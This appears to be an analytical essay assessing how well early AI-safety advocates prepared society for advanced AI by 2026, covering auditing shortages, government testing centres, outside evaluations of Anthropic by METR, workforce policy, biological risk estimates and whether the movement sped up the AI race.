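Miles Brundage has worked on the problem at a university, a company and a non-profit, and his assessments are gloomy. He was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence when he resigned in October 2024. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his conclusion that no leading laboratory was ready and that "the world is also not ready". By "ready" he meant able to develop, use and govern increasingly capable AI safely and for the general good. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. Whether everyone was on course to be ready in time was, he thought, a separate question. OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams.

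Later that year Brundage wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, which it did not get. In early 2026, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he set a lower goal of removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that people could have made if AI had progressed more slowly and serious governance had begun earlier. He was not sure even this was possible. He hoped to avoid the worst outcomes, such as an engineered disease that kills billions, but expected that society would fail to prevent some lesser disasters. He also listed chances he thought society had missed in 2025.

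| Chance missed | What went wrong, according to Brundage |
|---|---|
| Strong regulation | Lobbyists weakened the new state laws. Companies must publish a safety policy, but it can be a bad one, and no outsider has to check that they follow it. |
| Preventing misuse | Governments cut spending on public health and did not commit to buying vaccines in advance. Work on fixing widely shared software had barely begun. |
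| Safety and security research | Projects were small and short of money, and companies withheld information that researchers needed. |
| Auditing | There were too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of companies, so they would have to concentrate on a few dozen at most. |

Brundage runs a non-profit that works on auditing, so he has an interest in the last item. Still, the list is useful because it separates failures of preparation from failures of politics. Better research in 2017 would probably not have stopped lobbyists from weakening a bill in 2025, or persuaded governments to keep paying for public health. But the shortage of auditors was a failure of preparation, because training them takes years and someone could have started before knowing exactly which models they would examine.

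GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, described a similar shortage in government at the start of 2026, writing that expertise in the most important institutions, especially public ones, is normally "uncomfortably scarce". Officials often also lack basic facts, such as how much AI is raising productivity or whether it makes terrorism easier. GovAI trains people for these posts, so it benefits if readers believe him, but the careers of people who worked on *Trust but Verify* support his point. Six of them had changed employers by the time it came out. Two had gone to AI companies, two to the funder Coefficient Giving, one to a research institute and only one to a government body, California's Office of Emergency Services.

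### Who checks the laboratories?

The US government crash-tests some new cars and publishes the results, but it does nothing comparable for AI. In November 2026 ABC News reported that the American AI testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the centre had recently begun sending informal reports to the White House. Critics worried officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped the attention would bring more money.

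Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through companies. In October the data company Scale AI published a test of chemistry-related risks that it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Congress may also give the centre a firmer legal basis. In June a House committee approved a bill to establish it in law, an early step towards passage, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

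The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. That month President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. AI companies have a poor record of policing themselves. In July, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that an outside review had found that leading companies had quietly retreated from some of their safety protocols.

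Private evaluators have filled part of the gap. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had to rely entirely on what Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing. METR had far more access the following month for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside group had examined a leading laboratory's private data and publicly disagreed with the laboratory, which nobody could have done in 2016.

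The public could not check the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might have helped competitors. METR was free to say that important evidence was missing.

Amodei promised in September to give evaluators such as METR continuous access, much like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because a bank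 that shuts out its supervisor has to answer to the state. The social ties matter too, but METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic suggests that they have not kept it from disagreeing publicly.

### Preparing for job losses and attacks

In July 2026, more than 200 economists called for urgent policies on AI and work. Their warning could have come from a paper on AI governance written ten years earlier: "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*).

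Most preparation for job losses still consists of recommendations. On 2 December a bipartisan American task force, run jointly by a think tank and the chipmaker Nvidia, published 19 recommendations covering better employment data, education, support for workers and ways to share the gains. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* reports that the task force wants governments, employers and others to design or carry them out, ideally within 12 to 24 months. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will displace does not justify delaying help for workers.

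Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts that the effects will differ between groups of workers, and therefore recommends targeted policies that governments can adjust over sweeping measures. If that is right, the lack of a comprehensive plan matters less, though even targeted policies need data on who is losing work.

The early researchers deserve little credit or blame for how well society prepared for job losses, because they had mostly left that subject to the larger group of experts already studying it. Despite those experts' work, most proposals had still not been put into practice in late 2026, which suggests that a shortage of research was never the main obstacle.

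Biological attacks are closer to the early agenda. In 2025 GovAI researchers asked specialists when language models would reach certain abilities relevant to biology, and found that the models had already passed levels the specialists did not expect until after 2030. Luca Righetti, also at GovAI, considered a scenario in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%.

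Righetti estimated 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Since the chance of an epidemic rises by 0.85 percentage points, this implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). Reviewers arrived at similar middle estimates, though all of them were very uncertain. Righetti also thought safeguards could greatly reduce the risk.

Almost nobody was producing estimates like this in 2016. A health ministry can weigh them against the price of vaccines, but it also has to act on them, and Brundage complains that governments were cutting public health budgets in the same year. The early work seems to have improved society's understanding of the danger more than its defences against it.

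### Did the early worriers speed up the race?

A harsher charge is that people who worried about AI made the danger worse. They persuaded ambitious people that AI would be the most important technology in history, and some of those people went on to build it. They also helped companies with money, staff and introductions. Demis Hassabis spoke at the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference on AI in January 2011, soon after co-founding DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several had long-standing links with effective altruism.

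Each new company added a competitor, which usually increases the danger in the early race model. The early group also disagrees about the race. Amodei now argues that democracies must stay ahead of China, while Brundage thinks this view encourages companies to cut corners on safety and makes an attack on Taiwan more likely.

The usual defence is that someone was going to build powerful AI, and it is better to have careful people involved. Brundage made a version of this argument as he left OpenAI, saying that a laboratory's culture matters a great deal because regulation governs so few of its decisions. OpenAI's record is not encouraging. Obsolete looked up the 29 OpenAI staff credited on four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, and found only five still at the company in October 2024. OpenAI also disbanded a team meant to work out how to control superintelligence, and reportedly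 never gave it the computing power it had promised.

Board seats and jobs at OpenAI did not give people who favored caution lasting control of the company. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter asking for him back. Brundage was one of the first to sign.

Anthropic is better evidence that the early work helped. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's safety index in summer 2026, and Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that Anthropic led in five of six areas. The same panel criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and the industry did very badly on preventing existential risks, so coming first was a modest achievement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that a company can be better than the alternatives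 and still not good enough. He adds that Anthropic's very good models are "not entirely a good thing", presumably because they push its rivals to go faster.

Whether the early start was worth some acceleration of AI depends partly on when preparation is most productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people worked on AI policy each year from 2016 to 2022, and that 1,000 people a year work on it just before transformative AI arrives. The seven early years then add up to 350 person-years. If the movement also brought transformative AI forward by more than about four months, society lost more person-years of preparation than it gained.

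This example is too simple, because the early people trained and recruited many of the later ones. Without them, there might have been 500 people at the end instead of 1,000. But the example still shows why even a small acceleration could matter, and why listing the institutes that the early people founded is not enough to defend their work.

Nobody knows how much the movement sped up AI. Google had money, chips and excellent researchers, who in 2017 invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It would probably have built powerful chatbots eventually without OpenAI. But ChatGPT set off a rush, and OpenAI might not have existed, or might have been much smaller, if Musk and others had not worried about AI. The charge is serious, though not proven, because the movement probably brought some advances forward, perhaps by months and possibly by years.

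### Being right and having an effect

Some people who dismissed worries about AI in 2015 had changed their minds by 2026. One argued that the early worriers "have been right a lot" and have earned more trust when they make other strange predictions. The worriers had expected a technology that barely existed to become enormously important, and had staked their careers on it while most computer scientists, banks and insurers made no preparations. Their forecasting record partly supports this argument, since they correctly expected rapid progress when many experts did not.

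Commenters objected that people can be right about AI without having an effect on it. Films such as *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before there were AI policy institutes, and the recent progress of language models might have alarmed governments by itself. One commenter doubted that campaigners had contributed much to Australia's plans for an AI safety institute, because the government seemed to talk mostly about fake pornography and jobs. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so they might have paid for much of the safety research anyway.

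Defenders pointed to better-staffed government institutes, outside evaluators such as METR, and many people trained to work on the problem. They conceded that some of this would have happened without the movement, but argued that it would have happened later, and that earlier is better. Another commenter replied that these are all intermediate steps, and that the sceptics had asked whether such steps reduce the danger at all. The defenders answered that AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is fair, but it also means they cannot yet claim to have succeeded.

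The objection applies most strongly to policy. Someone could correctly predict in 2016 that AI would transform the world without knowing whether licences, export controls or open publication would help, and Flynn and Muehlhauser said that they did not know. A good forecasting record is a much stronger reason to listen when the same people warn that a danger is close than to adopt the laws they propose.
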